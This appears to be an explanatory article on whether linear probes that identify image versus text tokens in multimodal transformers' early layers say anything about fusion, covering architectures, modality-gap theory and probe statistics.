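# Linear probes for modality identity in the early layers of multimodal transformers, and what they show about fusion

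## How images and text enter one transformer, and what fusion means

A multimodal transformer is a neural network that processes more than one kind of input, such as images, audio and text, in one stack of layers. Chatbots that can answer questions about a photograph use networks like this. The network represents each piece of input as a long list of numbers. Given one of these lists from an early layer, a very simple classifier can often identify whether it came from the image or the text. Whether this means the network has not yet combined the two at that layer depends on how images enter the network and on what "combined" means.

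### From a photograph to an answer

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open model that interpretability researchers often study. One of the paper's examples is a photograph of a man in a yellow shirt with a question about the shirt's color.

A tokenizer splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a learned vector for each number. A photograph has no vocabulary numbers, so LLaVA-1.5 runs it through CLIP, a separate vision encoder trained on pictures paired with captions. CLIP turns a 336 × 336 pixel picture into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 vectors, one per patch, as *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) describes. The encoder has 24 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), so a lot of visual processing happens before the language model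 starts.

CLIP's vectors do not fit the language model's input, and a small adapter converts them. In the first LLaVA the adapter was a single matrix, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, wrote as

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v,$$

where $Z_v$ is the encoder's output and $H_v$ has the same dimension as the word vectors. They first trained $W$ alone, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, with the encoder and the language model frozen. They compared this stage to "training a compatible visual tokenizer for the frozen LLM". LLaVA-1.5 has a two-layer network in place of $W$. The 576 results join the word vectors in one sequence, and that sequence, the input to the language model's first block, counts as layer 0.

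From there on the language model (Vicuna, with 32 layers) applies the same weights at every position. Each position carries one vector, its hidden state, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$. Leaving out the normalization steps, the next layer computes

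$$a_i = \sum_{\text{heads}} W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, h_j^{(l)}, \qquad h_i^{(l+1)} = h_i^{(l)} + a_i + \mathrm{MLP}\big(h_i^{(l)} + a_i\big).$$

The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. Attention, the term $a_i$, is the only operation that moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the hidden state at each position $j$ by $W_V$, scales it by a weight $A_{ij}$, sums the results over all $j$, and writes the sum into the stream at position $i$ through $W_O$. The weights for each $i$ sum to one, and the head computes them by comparing hidden states, with $A_{ij}$ proportional to $\exp(h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j)$, up to a scaling constant in the exponent. As Elhage and colleagues point out, whatever enters the stream, including the vector at layer 0, stays there unless a later layer removes it.

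The condition $j \le i$ in the sum is the causal mask, which lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions. If the photograph comes before the question, the question's positions can draw on the patches, but the patches cannot draw on the question. The patches' hidden states at each of the 32 layers therefore don't depend on what the user asks. If the question comes first, the patches can draw on the question, but not the reverse. When Liu and colleagues trained the first LLaVA, they picked one of the two orders at random for each conversation. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 4 12B, a 2026 model from Google DeepMind, expects text first, then images, then audio. Its image positions can therefore draw on the text but not on the audio.

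The model predicts its answer at the last position by converting the hidden state there into probabilities for the next token. For it to answer "yellow" because the shirt is yellow, information about the shirt must move from the image patches to that position.

### The designs, and where each one marks modality

Some models take in images differently from LLaVA. Ogata and Nakashima (2026), in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, sort current models by what the transformer receives: features from a dedicated encoder, discrete codes, or lightly projected raw patches and audio frames. The differences matter for any classifier that tries to tell image from text, because each design makes the modality identifiable in some form before the first layer runs.

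**Encoder plus adapter.** Models that write about images usually join a vision encoder to a language model through a bridge module, or adapter, according to *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025). Some of these models put special marker tokens around the image to show where it starts and stops. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2026) lists Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Gemma 3 among the models with such markers, and LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision among those without. The image is identifiable even without markers, because its vectors come from the adapter, while word vectors come from a lookup table, and the image vectors sit together in one unbroken block. Some newer models feed in the image at layer 0 and also inject further encoder features into the language model's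 early layers, using a technique called DeepStack, which *Through the LENS* (2026) discusses.

Flamingo, an earlier model that Liu and colleagues mention as an alternative to their own scheme, uses **cross-attention**. It keeps image vectors out of the text sequence and adds attention layers through which the word positions take in image information. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) compares a related kind of layer-by-layer integration with LLaVA's approach of placing visual tokens in the sequence. Cross-attention keeps the two inputs fully distinguishable because visual content enters through its own weights, so a classifier trained on the language model's positions would have only text positions to classify.

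Chameleon and Emu3 represent images as discrete tokens. A learned image tokenizer replaces each small region with the nearest entry in a codebook, and the transformer looks up a vector for that entry as it does for a word. According to *MoMa* (2024), a follow-up paper, Chameleon encodes a 512 × 512 image as 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries, which make up an eighth of its 65,536-entry vocabulary. *Emu3* (2024) describes encoding an image of the same size as 4,096 tokens from a codebook of 32,768. The model also uses markers for the start and end of the visual input, the start of the codes and the end of each row, plus a line of text giving the resolution. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) takes the same approach with a codebook of 131,072.

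In a shared vocabulary, each token still belongs to exactly one modality. *FuseLIP* (2025), which uses this scheme for a search model, specifies "a single vocabulary of non-overlapping text and vision tokens", so a token's number alone identifies its modality. The scheme does change the training signal. Emu3 is trained to predict image tokens (at half weight) as well as words, whereas LLaVA's training scores only the words of the answer.

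**Encoder-free** models drop the vision encoder, and Fuyu and EVE were early examples. Gemma 4 12B drops the encoders for both images and audio. Its developers trained it from scratch on both together with text, so it is also a native multimodal model. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the model multiplies each patch of 48 × 48 pixels in three colors by one large matrix, adds learned vectors for the patch's horizontal and vertical coordinates, and normalizes the result. This module has 35 million parameters and replaces an encoder of 550 million. Grootendorst calculates in *A Visual Guide to Gemma 4 12B* that the matrix accounts for about 26 million of the 35 million, since it maps the 6,912 numbers in a patch to a vector of 3,840. For audio, one linear projection turns each 40-millisecond slice of 640 raw samples into a token. Neither the image nor the audio input passes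 through attention before layer 0.

Even so, three different maps produce the three kinds of vector, and only image patches receive the two-dimensional coordinates. Gemma 4 12B also uses sliding-window attention in five of every six layers, where each position can attend only to nearby positions. Only the remaining layers cover the whole input, so two tokens far apart in a long prompt may have few layers in which to interact directly.

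**Single-stream and two-stream models.** The vocabulary of "fusion" is older than any of these systems. Around 2019 and 2020 researchers extended BERT, a text model without a causal mask, to pairs of images and sentences. An object detector supplied vectors for regions of the image. UNITER put regions and words into one transformer (a single stream), and it added a type embedding: one learned vector for every text position and another for every image position, a modality label in the most literal sense. LXMERT ran two separate stacks and then let them exchange information in dedicated layers. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) shows that the two designs differ mainly in which attention they allow. Group the attention scores by language (L) and vision (V), with receiving positions as rows and sending positions as columns:

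$$S = \begin{pmatrix} S_{LL} & S_{LV} \\ S_{VL} & S_{VV} \end{pmatrix}.$$

A single-stream layer computes all four blocks of the attention matrix. LXMERT's within-modality layers compute only the diagonal blocks, and its cross-modality layers compute only the off-diagonal ones. In LLaVA, when the photograph comes before the question, the causal mask removes $S_{VL}$, so information can pass between the two only through $S_{LV}$.

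Engineers call a design "early fusion" when one transformer receives both modalities starting at its first layer, and "late fusion" when separate encoders process them first. These terms describe where the modalities can mix. Ogata and Nakashima write that "architectural unification does not necessarily imply computational unification". For example, Chameleon's first layer can mix image and text, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that it does.

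### Linear probes, and the difference between modality and content

To find out what the hidden states at some layer contain, researchers commonly freeze the model, collect hidden states, and train a small classifier on them. When that classifier is linear it is a linear probe. For two modalities it computes

$$p(\text{image} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

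where $h$ is one hidden state and training adjusts only the vector $w$ and the number $b$. The probe amounts to a flat boundary through the space of hidden states, with "image" on one side and "text" on the other. A property is linearly recoverable if a probe predicts it on held-out data well above suitable controls, such as a probe trained on shuffled labels.

The labels for this task require no manual annotation, because the software that prepares the input already tracks which modality each position holds. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026), for instance, picks out Gemma's audio positions by the identifier that the model assigns to audio tokens.

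Modality identity is the kind of input a token came from, and it also reveals little about the token's content, meaning what it depicts or says. Tokens of the same modality can have unrelated content, as the words "yellow" and "mortgage" do, and a patch of yellow shirt shares content with the word "yellow" despite the difference in modality. A photograph of a stop sign contains a written word, but its tokens are still image tokens. Linear probes can also predict content. Ogata and Nakashima average the hidden states over all of an image's positions and train a linear classifier to name one of 31 concepts, using $W_l z + b_l$ with a separate $W_l$ for each layer $l$. The procedure is nearly the same as for a modality probe, but the model has to work out the concept from pixels, whereas the input pipeline supplies the modality.

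### Two senses of fusion

Papers on multimodal models use "fusion" to mean two different things, sometimes without saying which. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) calls a single component the "fusion or alignment mechanism".

Fusion can mean information transfer, where content from one modality reaches token positions of another and affects the output. *Where Does Vision Meet Language?* (2026) uses this sense. It masks the visual tokens at successive layers and considers fusion largely complete once masking no longer makes the answers worse.

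In the other sense, fusion means alignment, where the same content has similar representations whichever modality it came from. *Through the LENS* uses this sense. It sorts hidden states into local clusters and calls a cluster mixed when neither modality makes up 80% or more of its members. The opposite condition, in which images and text occupy separate regions, is called the modality gap. *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) measures both similarity and attention routing, on the grounds that similarity alone does not explain the mechanism.

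The yellow shirt example shows that a model could have either without the other. Suppose the shirt's patches encode their color along a direction $u$, text positions encode the meaning of "yellow" along a direction $t$, and $u$ and $t$ are orthogonal. One attention head with $W_O W_V u = t$ is enough to transfer the color information to a text position. When the last position attends to the patches, the head reads $u$ and writes $t$, and the model answers correctly even though no image vector looked like a text vector.

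In the second case, the adapter is so good that $u = t$, but $A_{ij}$ is zero whenever $i$ is a text position and $j$ is a patch. The picture and the word match perfectly, but the model has to predict the color without any information from the picture. CLIP on its own is close to this case. It encodes images and captions in separate networks that are trained to give matching pairs similar embeddings, and neither network receives anything from the other while it runs.

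### The inference in question

Linear probes can read modality in early layers. Hua and colleagues, for example, separated image from caption tokens perfectly at layer 0. Concluding from this that fusion comes later requires the premise, usually unstated, that a linear probe should no longer be able to tell the modalities apart after fusion. This is somewhat plausible if fusion means alignment, because a probe can't separate vectors that coincide. It is much less obvious if fusion means information transfer. A text position that has just received the color of a shirt from the image is still a text position, and its residual stream may still contain the vector it started with.

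The meaning of "early" also varies between models. Layer 1 of LLaVA-1.5 comes after 24 layers of CLIP, while layer 1 of Gemma 4 12B comes after one matrix multiplication and some bookkeeping, so the same layer number can follow very different amounts of visual processing. The conclusion that most fusion happens after the early layers might still be right, even if the argument from modality probes is wrong. Harwath and colleagues also place most cross-modal mixing in Gemma 4 12B after an initial run of layers, but they do so by changing the context around a fixed image or recording, without using a modality classifier.

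## Theory: why modality is easy to read linearly, and what that leaves open

A linear probe can separate image tokens from text tokens even when the difference between them is too small to notice in any single coordinate of the hidden state, so high probe accuracy is weaker evidence about fusion than it seems.

### How small a difference is enough

Suppose the hidden states of image tokens form a Gaussian cloud around a mean $\mu_I$, those of text tokens form another around $\mu_T$, and both clouds have the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. Image and text tokens are equally common. A probe projects each hidden state onto its weight vector $w$ and compares the result with a threshold. Along $w$ each cloud becomes a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma\lVert w\rVert$, and the two centers lie $w\cdot(\mu_I-\mu_T)$ apart. The best threshold is halfway between them, and the probe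 misclassifies a token only if it strays more than half that distance toward the other center. So

$$\text{accuracy}(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot(\mu_I-\mu_T)}{2\sigma\lVert w\rVert}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The fraction is largest when $w$ points straight from one mean to the other. If the means are a distance $\delta$ apart, the best linear accuracy is

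$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2\sigma}\right).$$

Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 independent coordinates (Gemma 4 12B has 3,840), and the means of the two modalities differ by $0.1\sigma$ in each. A probe that uses one coordinate has an accuracy of $\Phi(0.05)$, or about 52%. But the squared differences add up, so the means are $0.1\sigma\times\sqrt{4096} = 6.4\sigma$ apart, and a probe that uses all the coordinates has an accuracy of $\Phi(3.2)$, or about 99.9%. With 100 coordinates the accuracy would be 69%, and with 1,000 it would be 94%.

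The word "independent" matters here. If the coordinates have a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best accuracy is $\Phi(\Delta/2)$ with

$$\Delta = \sqrt{(\mu_I-\mu_T)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mu_I-\mu_T)},$$

a standard result that *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (2023) states as an error rate. Let every pair of the 4,096 coordinates have a correlation of 0.1, and let every shift go in the same direction. Accuracy falls to 56%, because tokens of the same modality already vary a great deal along the direction in which all the coordinates rise together. If half the shifts go up and half go down, accuracy stays above 99.9%. So the size of the shift matters only relative to how much tokens vary in that direction.

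In real models, the differences between modalities can also be concentrated in a few dimensions. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, found that in the final embeddings of CLIP-style models, most dimensions had nearly the same mean for images and captions, but a few had very different means. Two dimensions were enough to separate the modalities perfectly.

The formula gives an upper bound because it assumes that the means and covariances are known, while a real probe has to estimate its weights from examples. For 4,096 coordinates, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and *Optimal estimation of functionals of high-dimensional mean and covariance matrix* (2019) notes that in high dimensions the standard method can do no better than guessing. More examples help, but the 576 patches of one photograph are far from independent.

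### Why training accuracy proves nothing

With too few examples, a probe can look perfect on its training data when there is nothing to find. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many ways a flat boundary can split a set of points. His result applies to points in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to the full dimension. For $N$ such points in $d$ dimensions, the number of two-way labelings that a linear classifier can reproduce exactly is

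$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

*Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives the version for boundaries through the origin. The sum there stops one term earlier because those boundaries lack the probe's adjustable threshold $b$, which acts as one extra dimension.

When $N \le d+1$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals $2^N$, the number of possible labelings. So a linear classifier in 4,096 dimensions can fit any labels on 4,097 points, including random ones. Seven photographs in LLaVA-1.5 produce 4,032 patches, fewer than this limit. At 8,194 points, the classifier can still fit exactly half of all labelings.

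Hidden states don't satisfy Cover's assumption of general position very well. In LLaVA-1.5, for example, every occurrence of the word "the" has the same vector at layer 0, so no classifier can give two of them different labels. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) extend Cover's count to data concentrated on low-dimensional structures, where general position usually fails, and show that the dimension of the structure replaces the nominal one. If hidden states lay in general position within a 200-dimensional subspace, a probe could fit most labelings of up to about 400 points, however many coordinates each point had. This weakens the objection to training accuracy but doesn't remove it, because nobody knows in advance how many dimensions the hidden states fill. Testing on held-out tokens resolves the objection, because a boundary fitted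 to coin flips gets about half of them right.

### Where the difference comes from

In an encoder-based model, the obvious source is the input itself. There is no reason to expect the adapter's vectors and the lookup table's vectors to have the same average, and *Mind the Gap No More* (2026) uses such a difference in means to prove that separate embeddings start with a gap. The vectors also differ in what they encode. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) looked up nearest neighbors at layer 0 of PaliGemma, an encoder-based model with 18 layers. A word's neighbors were mostly its spelling variants, while an image patch's neighbors were visually related patches. This evidence comes from a few hand-picked words and patches, but it fits the design, since the patches have already been through a vision encoder and the words have not yet been processed.

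A less obvious reason modality is easy to read linearly is the architecture of neural networks. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) took 5,000 embeddings from each of three trained networks and measured the cosine similarity of every pair within each network. The averages were 0.56, 0.47 and 0.51, whereas embeddings pointing in all directions would average near zero. Each network's outputs therefore occupied a narrow cone, which the paper calls the cone effect. The average rose to 0.99 in a network with random weights, so training is not the cause. The cone also appeared when the inputs were random noise.

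Nonlinear activations appear to cause the cone effect, in which a network's outputs cluster around one direction, since random networks without them showed little of it. ReLU, a common activation, sets negative numbers to zero, so its outputs have a positive average whatever the input. The next layer's random weights turn that average into a shift in one direction, shared by every output. Liang and colleagues prove that a random layer with ReLU very probably brings two inputs closer in angle, unless they are already nearly parallel. The direction of the shift depends on the random weights. When Liang and colleagues initialized one architecture 25 times and fed it the same data, they got 25 distinct cones. The outputs of two encoders therefore start out separated even if both process the same data.

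Researchers disagree about whether this explains the modality gap in trained models like CLIP. CLIP's contrastive loss trains the model to make matching image-caption pairs more similar than non-matching ones. Liang and colleagues argued that the cones create the gap and that this loss preserves it. Their own experiment shows that initialization can't be the only cause. They removed the gap before training, leaving the average image and caption embeddings 0.04 apart, but training reopened it to 0.75. In an ordinary run, the gap ended at 1.30.

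Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap to an information imbalance instead. A caption mentions one or two objects, and the image contains much more, so the image encoder cannot predict which details the caption will include. That limits how similar a matching pair can become. Training can then reduce the loss further only by making non-matching pairs less similar, which pushes all images away from all captions. They tested this with synthetic pictures of digits that varied in color, size and thickness. The more of these attributes the captions listed, the smaller the gap became, and complete captions closed it even when it started wide, which the cone account doesn't predict.

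Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, attribute the modality gap to the contrastive loss itself. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, gave both encoders identical images, and aligned their outputs before training, so there were no separate modalities, mismatched pairs or missing information. After training on 2,048 images, the loss reached zero and the centers of the two sets of embeddings were only 0.06 apart. But a linear classifier could identify which encoder produced an embedding with 100% accuracy on held-out data, up from 50% at the start of training. Schrodi and colleagues repeated the experiment and also found a distance of 0.06. When they randomly cropped one image of the pair half the time, so that it carried less information, the distance grew to 0.27.

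Schrodi and colleagues better explain why gaps in real models are large. But a linear probe doesn't need a large gap, so the experiment by Fahim and colleagues is more instructive for probing. Their two encoders processed the same pictures and matched them perfectly, and the probe still separated the outputs perfectly.

All three papers study pairs of encoders trained with a contrastive loss. LLaVA's language model learns to predict words, so the papers' accounts of training don't apply to it directly. The cone effect applies in part, because it needs only two networks with separate random weights, and an adapter and a word embedding table start out similarly unrelated.

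### Why the difference tends to persist

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so a difference at layer 0 remains in the sum. Let $D^{(l)}$ be the mean image state minus the mean text state after layer $l$, and let $\bar{u}_I^{(l)}$ and $\bar{u}_T^{(l)}$ be the average updates that layer $l$ adds at image and text positions. Then

$$D^{(L)} = D^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\bar{u}_I^{(l)} - \bar{u}_T^{(l)}\right).$$

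$D^{(L)}$ is zero only if the updates add up to exactly $-D^{(0)}$. Updates made for other purposes are unlikely to do this. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64, so an unrelated update has only a small component along $D^{(0)}$.

Attention can mix the modalities heavily without changing the distance between the image and text clouds. If image and text positions all attend to the same patches through the same head, they all receive the same vector, which shifts both clouds equally.

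One reason probe accuracy can still fall is that later layers add variation, which increases the spread $\sigma$ while the difference between the modalities stays the same. In the earlier example, doubling the spread lowers the best accuracy from 99.9% to 95%, and quadrupling it lowers it to 79%. In practice, though, layers also treat the modalities differently, which adds new differences between them. *MoDES* (2025) found that the feed-forward blocks of a multimodal model changed text tokens more than image tokens, and that the two kinds of token remained visibly separate at every layer.

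The other reason is active removal. Suppose image positions carry an offset $+m/2$ and text positions carry $-m/2$. A head that attends only to its own position and has $W_O W_V m = -m$ reads the offset and writes its negative, leaving zero at both. An MLP could do the same. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such "memory management" in language models, including heads they describe as attending mainly to the present token and having large negative eigenvalues in $W_O W_V$.

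Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, measured this kind of removal in a four-layer text model. They tracked how much of one early attention head's output $b$ remained in the residual stream $a$, using the ratio $a\cdot b/\lVert b\rVert^2$. The ratio stayed close to 1 through the next layer. In the layer after that, six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and removed about 90% of the early head's output. When they stopped those heads from reading that output, the ratio stayed at 0.91 instead of falling to 0.12. Transformers can therefore learn to erase a direction, though this was one head in a small model, and the direction had nothing to do with modality.

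Training does not obviously push a multimodal model to erase modality in this way. LLaVA's training loss is computed only on the words of the answer, so nothing directly rewards image positions for resembling text positions, and the last layer's output at image positions has no effect on the answer. A consistent offset could even be useful, because attention heads weight positions by comparing hidden states, and the offset would make image positions easy to find.

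PaliGemma's image tokens seem to change slowly. Shanbhag and colleagues compared each image token's hidden state before and after every layer and found that the cosine similarity stayed high through roughly the first ten layers, then declined to about 0.91. They also copied hidden states from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17. At image positions this barely changed the model's output probabilities (a divergence of 0.20, against 34 at text positions), which they take as proof that image representations hardly change across layers. The similarity scores are better evidence for this, because the copying experiment would give the same result if the image information needed for the answer had already been copied to other positions by layer 15. Changes to the image positions after that would not affect the output. Copying the early states into the middle layers had a larger effect (0.89), which fits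 this second explanation.

### A perfect probe on a fully fused model

If an offset survives, the question is whether it implies that fusion has not happened. A toy model shows that it doesn't. Let every hidden state be the sum of a content vector and a modality offset,

$$h_{\text{image}} = c + \tfrac{1}{2}m, \qquad h_{\text{text}} = c - \tfrac{1}{2}m,$$

with $m$ orthogonal to every possible content vector $c$. A patch of yellow shirt and the word "yellow" have the same $c$. A probe with $w = m$ and $b = 0$ gets every token right, because $m\cdot h$ is positive for images and negative for text.

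Content in this model is perfectly aligned. A color classifier that uses only the content directions gives the same answer for the patch and the word. Information transfer works too. Take an attention head whose $W_O W_V$ keeps content and discards $m$, and let the last position of the question attend to the shirt. If that position held $c_q - \tfrac{1}{2}m$ before, it now holds

$$c_q + c_{\text{yellow}} - \tfrac{1}{2}m,$$

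and the model can answer "yellow." The probe still labels the position as text, and it is right. Both senses of fusion hold completely, and accuracy is still 100%.

Raw similarity can mislead in the same way. If $m$ is twice as long as $c$, the patch and the word have a cosine similarity of zero, even though they have the same content.

Trained models can come close to this arrangement. The two image encoders of Fahim and colleagues do, and *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in six CLIP-family models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few learned directions. Some directions were active for only one modality and others for both. Removing the single-modality directions nearly eliminated the gap and left the models about as good as before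 at matching pictures with captions.

They also prove that this should happen under suitable conditions. Write an image embedding as $\omega_I + \gamma_I$ and a caption embedding as $\omega_T + \gamma_T$, where $\omega$ is specific to the modality and $\gamma$ is shared content. If $\omega_I$ and $\omega_T$ are orthogonal to each other and to all the shared content, the inner product is

$$(\omega_I + \gamma_I)\cdot(\omega_T + \gamma_T) = \gamma_I\cdot\gamma_T.$$

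The modality parts drop out when captions are compared, so deleting them can't change which caption matches best. But the analysis used the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original embeddings, and covered only paired encoders. A separate experiment would be needed to tell whether the same split exists inside a model like LLaVA, where both modalities share a stack of layers.

A perfect probe rules out the strictest kind of alignment, in which an image token and a text token with the same content have identical hidden states, but few claims about shared representations require this.

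### A failed probe on a model with no fusion

The inference also fails in the other direction. Suppose image tokens encode yellow as $+u$ and blue as $-u$, text tokens do the reverse, and the two colors are equally common. Each modality then consists of the same two vectors in the same proportions, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can identify the modality better than chance.

But the content is as misaligned as possible, and a color classifier trained on the patches gets every word wrong. If text positions also give zero attention to the image, the text receives no information from it either. Someone who used a failed modality probe as the criterion for fusion would conclude that this model had completely fused the two modalities.

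This example is contrived, because there is no particular reason to expect trained models to reverse their colors. More ordinarily, a failed linear probe can mislead by missing a real difference. The usual probe minimizes a logistic loss. With equally many image and text tokens, the gradient at $w = 0$ and $b = 0$ is $\tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_T - \mu_I)$ for $w$ and zero for $b$. If the two means coincide, both gradients are zero, and since the loss is convex, the best such probe outputs 50% for every token. The clouds could still have completely different shapes. Dhimoïla and colleagues found such a difference in CLIP embeddings. After they shifted the embeddings so that the image and caption means coincided, distances to nearby images still separated the two distributions well.

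### What image tokens cannot reveal under a causal mask

Input order creates another problem for models like LLaVA. When the image comes first, the causal mask lets the patches attend only to positions before the question, so their hidden states don't depend on the question at any layer. A fixed instruction placed before the image can still influence those states.

Blocking every text position from attending to any patch, in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5, would stop any information about the shirt from reaching the answer, but it would leave the hidden state of every patch exactly the same. A probe on image tokens therefore gives the same scores whether the model combines the image with the question in layer 2, in layer 20 or never.

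Transfer changes the hidden states at text positions, but a modality probe is poorly suited to detecting this because the offset need not change, as in the first toy model. Researchers would have to look for the transferred content, for example by predicting the color of the shirt from the last position of the question.

When the question comes before the image, probing the question's tokens can reveal nothing about transfer from the image, though the answer still comes last and can draw on both. PaliGemma, however, uses a mask that also lets image tokens attend to the prompt that follows them, and Shanbhag and colleagues measured a small but non-zero amount of this attention. The hidden states of its image tokens can therefore depend on the prompt, so the argument from the mask doesn't apply to this model.

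## Trained classifiers that name a token's modality

Hua and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether a linear probe can identify modality in real models. They probed only layer 0, as a small part of a study of whether vision-language models keep track of which input a piece of information came from.

### The test at layer 0

For each of 16 combinations of model and dataset, the researchers drew 200 image-caption pairs from Flickr30k or MSCOCO and took one image token and one caption token from each pair. They split the 400 layer-0 vectors into three parts with the same balance of modalities, trained a linear probe on two parts and tested it on the third, then rotated the parts. Held-out accuracy averaged 0.999 across the combinations. With randomly shuffled labels, it averaged 0.491, about chance.

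The paper calls this perfect accuracy, and 0.999 means only about six errors in 6,400 classifications. It reports no results for individual models. If each model ran on both datasets, the 16 combinations would cover eight of the study's 11 models.

Taking a single patch from each photograph was sensible, because patches of the same photograph resemble each other, and a probe trained on some of them can classify the rest correctly from that resemblance alone. The captions have a similar problem. A repeated word has the same vector at layer 0, so many caption tokens in the test part were probably in the training parts too. Shuffling the labels wouldn't reveal this, because each repeat of a word then gets its own random label. The overlap probably matters little here, since the probe also classified image tokens almost perfectly and those don't repeat. Still, a stricter test would keep all occurrences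 of a word in the same part.

### What the cosine similarities imply

Hua and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between pairs of tokens. It averaged 0.325 between two image tokens, 0.101 between two caption tokens, and 0.020 between an image token and a caption token. The first two values average to 0.21, which the paper gives as the similarity within a modality.

These numbers reveal how much the tokens of one modality have in common. Scale every vector to length one, and let $m_I$ and $m_T$ be the averages of the scaled image and text vectors. The cosine similarity of two scaled vectors is their inner product, and for tokens drawn independently, the average inner product equals the inner product of the averages:

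$$\mathbb{E}[x_I\cdot x_I'] = \lVert m_I\rVert^2 = 0.325, \qquad \mathbb{E}[x_T\cdot x_T'] = \lVert m_T\rVert^2 = 0.101, \qquad \mathbb{E}[x_I\cdot x_T] = m_I\cdot m_T = 0.020.$$

Each scaled vector has a squared length of one. On average that splits into $\lVert m\rVert^2$, which all tokens of the modality share, and the squared distance from the shared average. So the shared part makes up about a third of an image token's squared length and a tenth of a caption token's, or roughly a fifth overall. The two shared parts have a cosine similarity of

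$$\frac{0.020}{\sqrt{0.325}\,\sqrt{0.101}} \approx 0.11,$$

which corresponds to an angle of about 84°, so they are nearly orthogonal. The inputs to this calculation are averages over models, and an individual model could look different.

A difference this large is more than enough for a probe to tell the modalities apart. The two averages are $\sqrt{0.325+0.101-2(0.020)} \approx 0.62$ apart, and the remaining variation has an average squared length of about 0.79. If this variation is Gaussian and spreads evenly over $k$ dimensions, including the direction between the averages, the best accuracy is $\Phi\big(0.31\sqrt{k/0.79}\big)$, which reaches 99.9% at about $k = 80$. The vectors have thousands of dimensions, so the variation would have to be very concentrated for a well-trained probe to make many mistakes.

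Some of what caption tokens share is specific to captions rather than to text in general. If one caption token in six were "a", pairs in which both tokens are "a" would contribute 1/36, or about 0.028, to the 0.101. Image tokens from photographs may likewise share features that tokens from diagrams or screenshots lack.

### Layer 0 is not the early layers

At layer 0 no attention head in the language model has run yet, so no image content can have reached a text position. A layer-0 probe gives identical results for two models with the same adapter and word vectors, even if one combines image and text in its first block and the other never does. Its accuracy therefore can't count for or against fusion. Hua and colleagues used the probe for a different purpose, to test whether models have any cue to modality besides the marker tokens. Their result can't show that early layers keep the modalities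 apart, because it describes only the input to those layers.

To test the early layers, researchers would have to train a modality probe after each block. Nobody seems to have published such a sweep, either for images and text or for speech and text. The 2025 survey by Lin and colleagues has a section on linear probing in multimodal models, which covers probes for how models merge their inputs and for hallucinated objects, but not for modality identity. They name the need for labeled data as the method's main drawback. That can't explain the omission, since each token's modality is already known, but perhaps researchers assumed the answer was obvious.

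Some layer-by-layer studies train probes on labels other than a token's modality, so they don't supply the missing sweep. *Tri-PvP* (2026) gave models conflicting evidence in images, audio and text, and trained probes to predict which modality had biased the answer. Most of the probes beat chance within the first two layers, but the hidden states all came from the last token of the prompt, so this doesn't show that a token's modality can be decoded early. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) probed for a similar property, the modality a model prefers, and found that it emerged in the middle to late layers. In *When Audio and Text Disagree* (2025), a support vector machine classified inputs to an audio-language model as faithful or adversarial, where adversarial inputs are those in which audio and text disagree. Its accuracy was 48% at layer 1 and 93% at layer 16. Unlike modality, agreement between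 inputs is something the model has to compute, so it makes sense that accuracy starts around chance.

For speech, the nearest counterpart is *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026), which uses the logit lens. This method applies the model's output layer to intermediate hidden states to get next-token probabilities. With speech as input, most of the probability was on speech tokens in layers 0–2, on text tokens from there until about layer 25, and on speech tokens again in layers 26–28. With text as input, text tokens dominated throughout. A trained probe might still identify the speech positions in the middle layers, because a hidden state can produce high probabilities for text tokens while keeping an offset that marks it as speech.

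Other studies of speech and text compare hidden states without a modality classifier. They include *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025), *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) and, for models that also take images, *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026).

### A perfect probe for the wrong property

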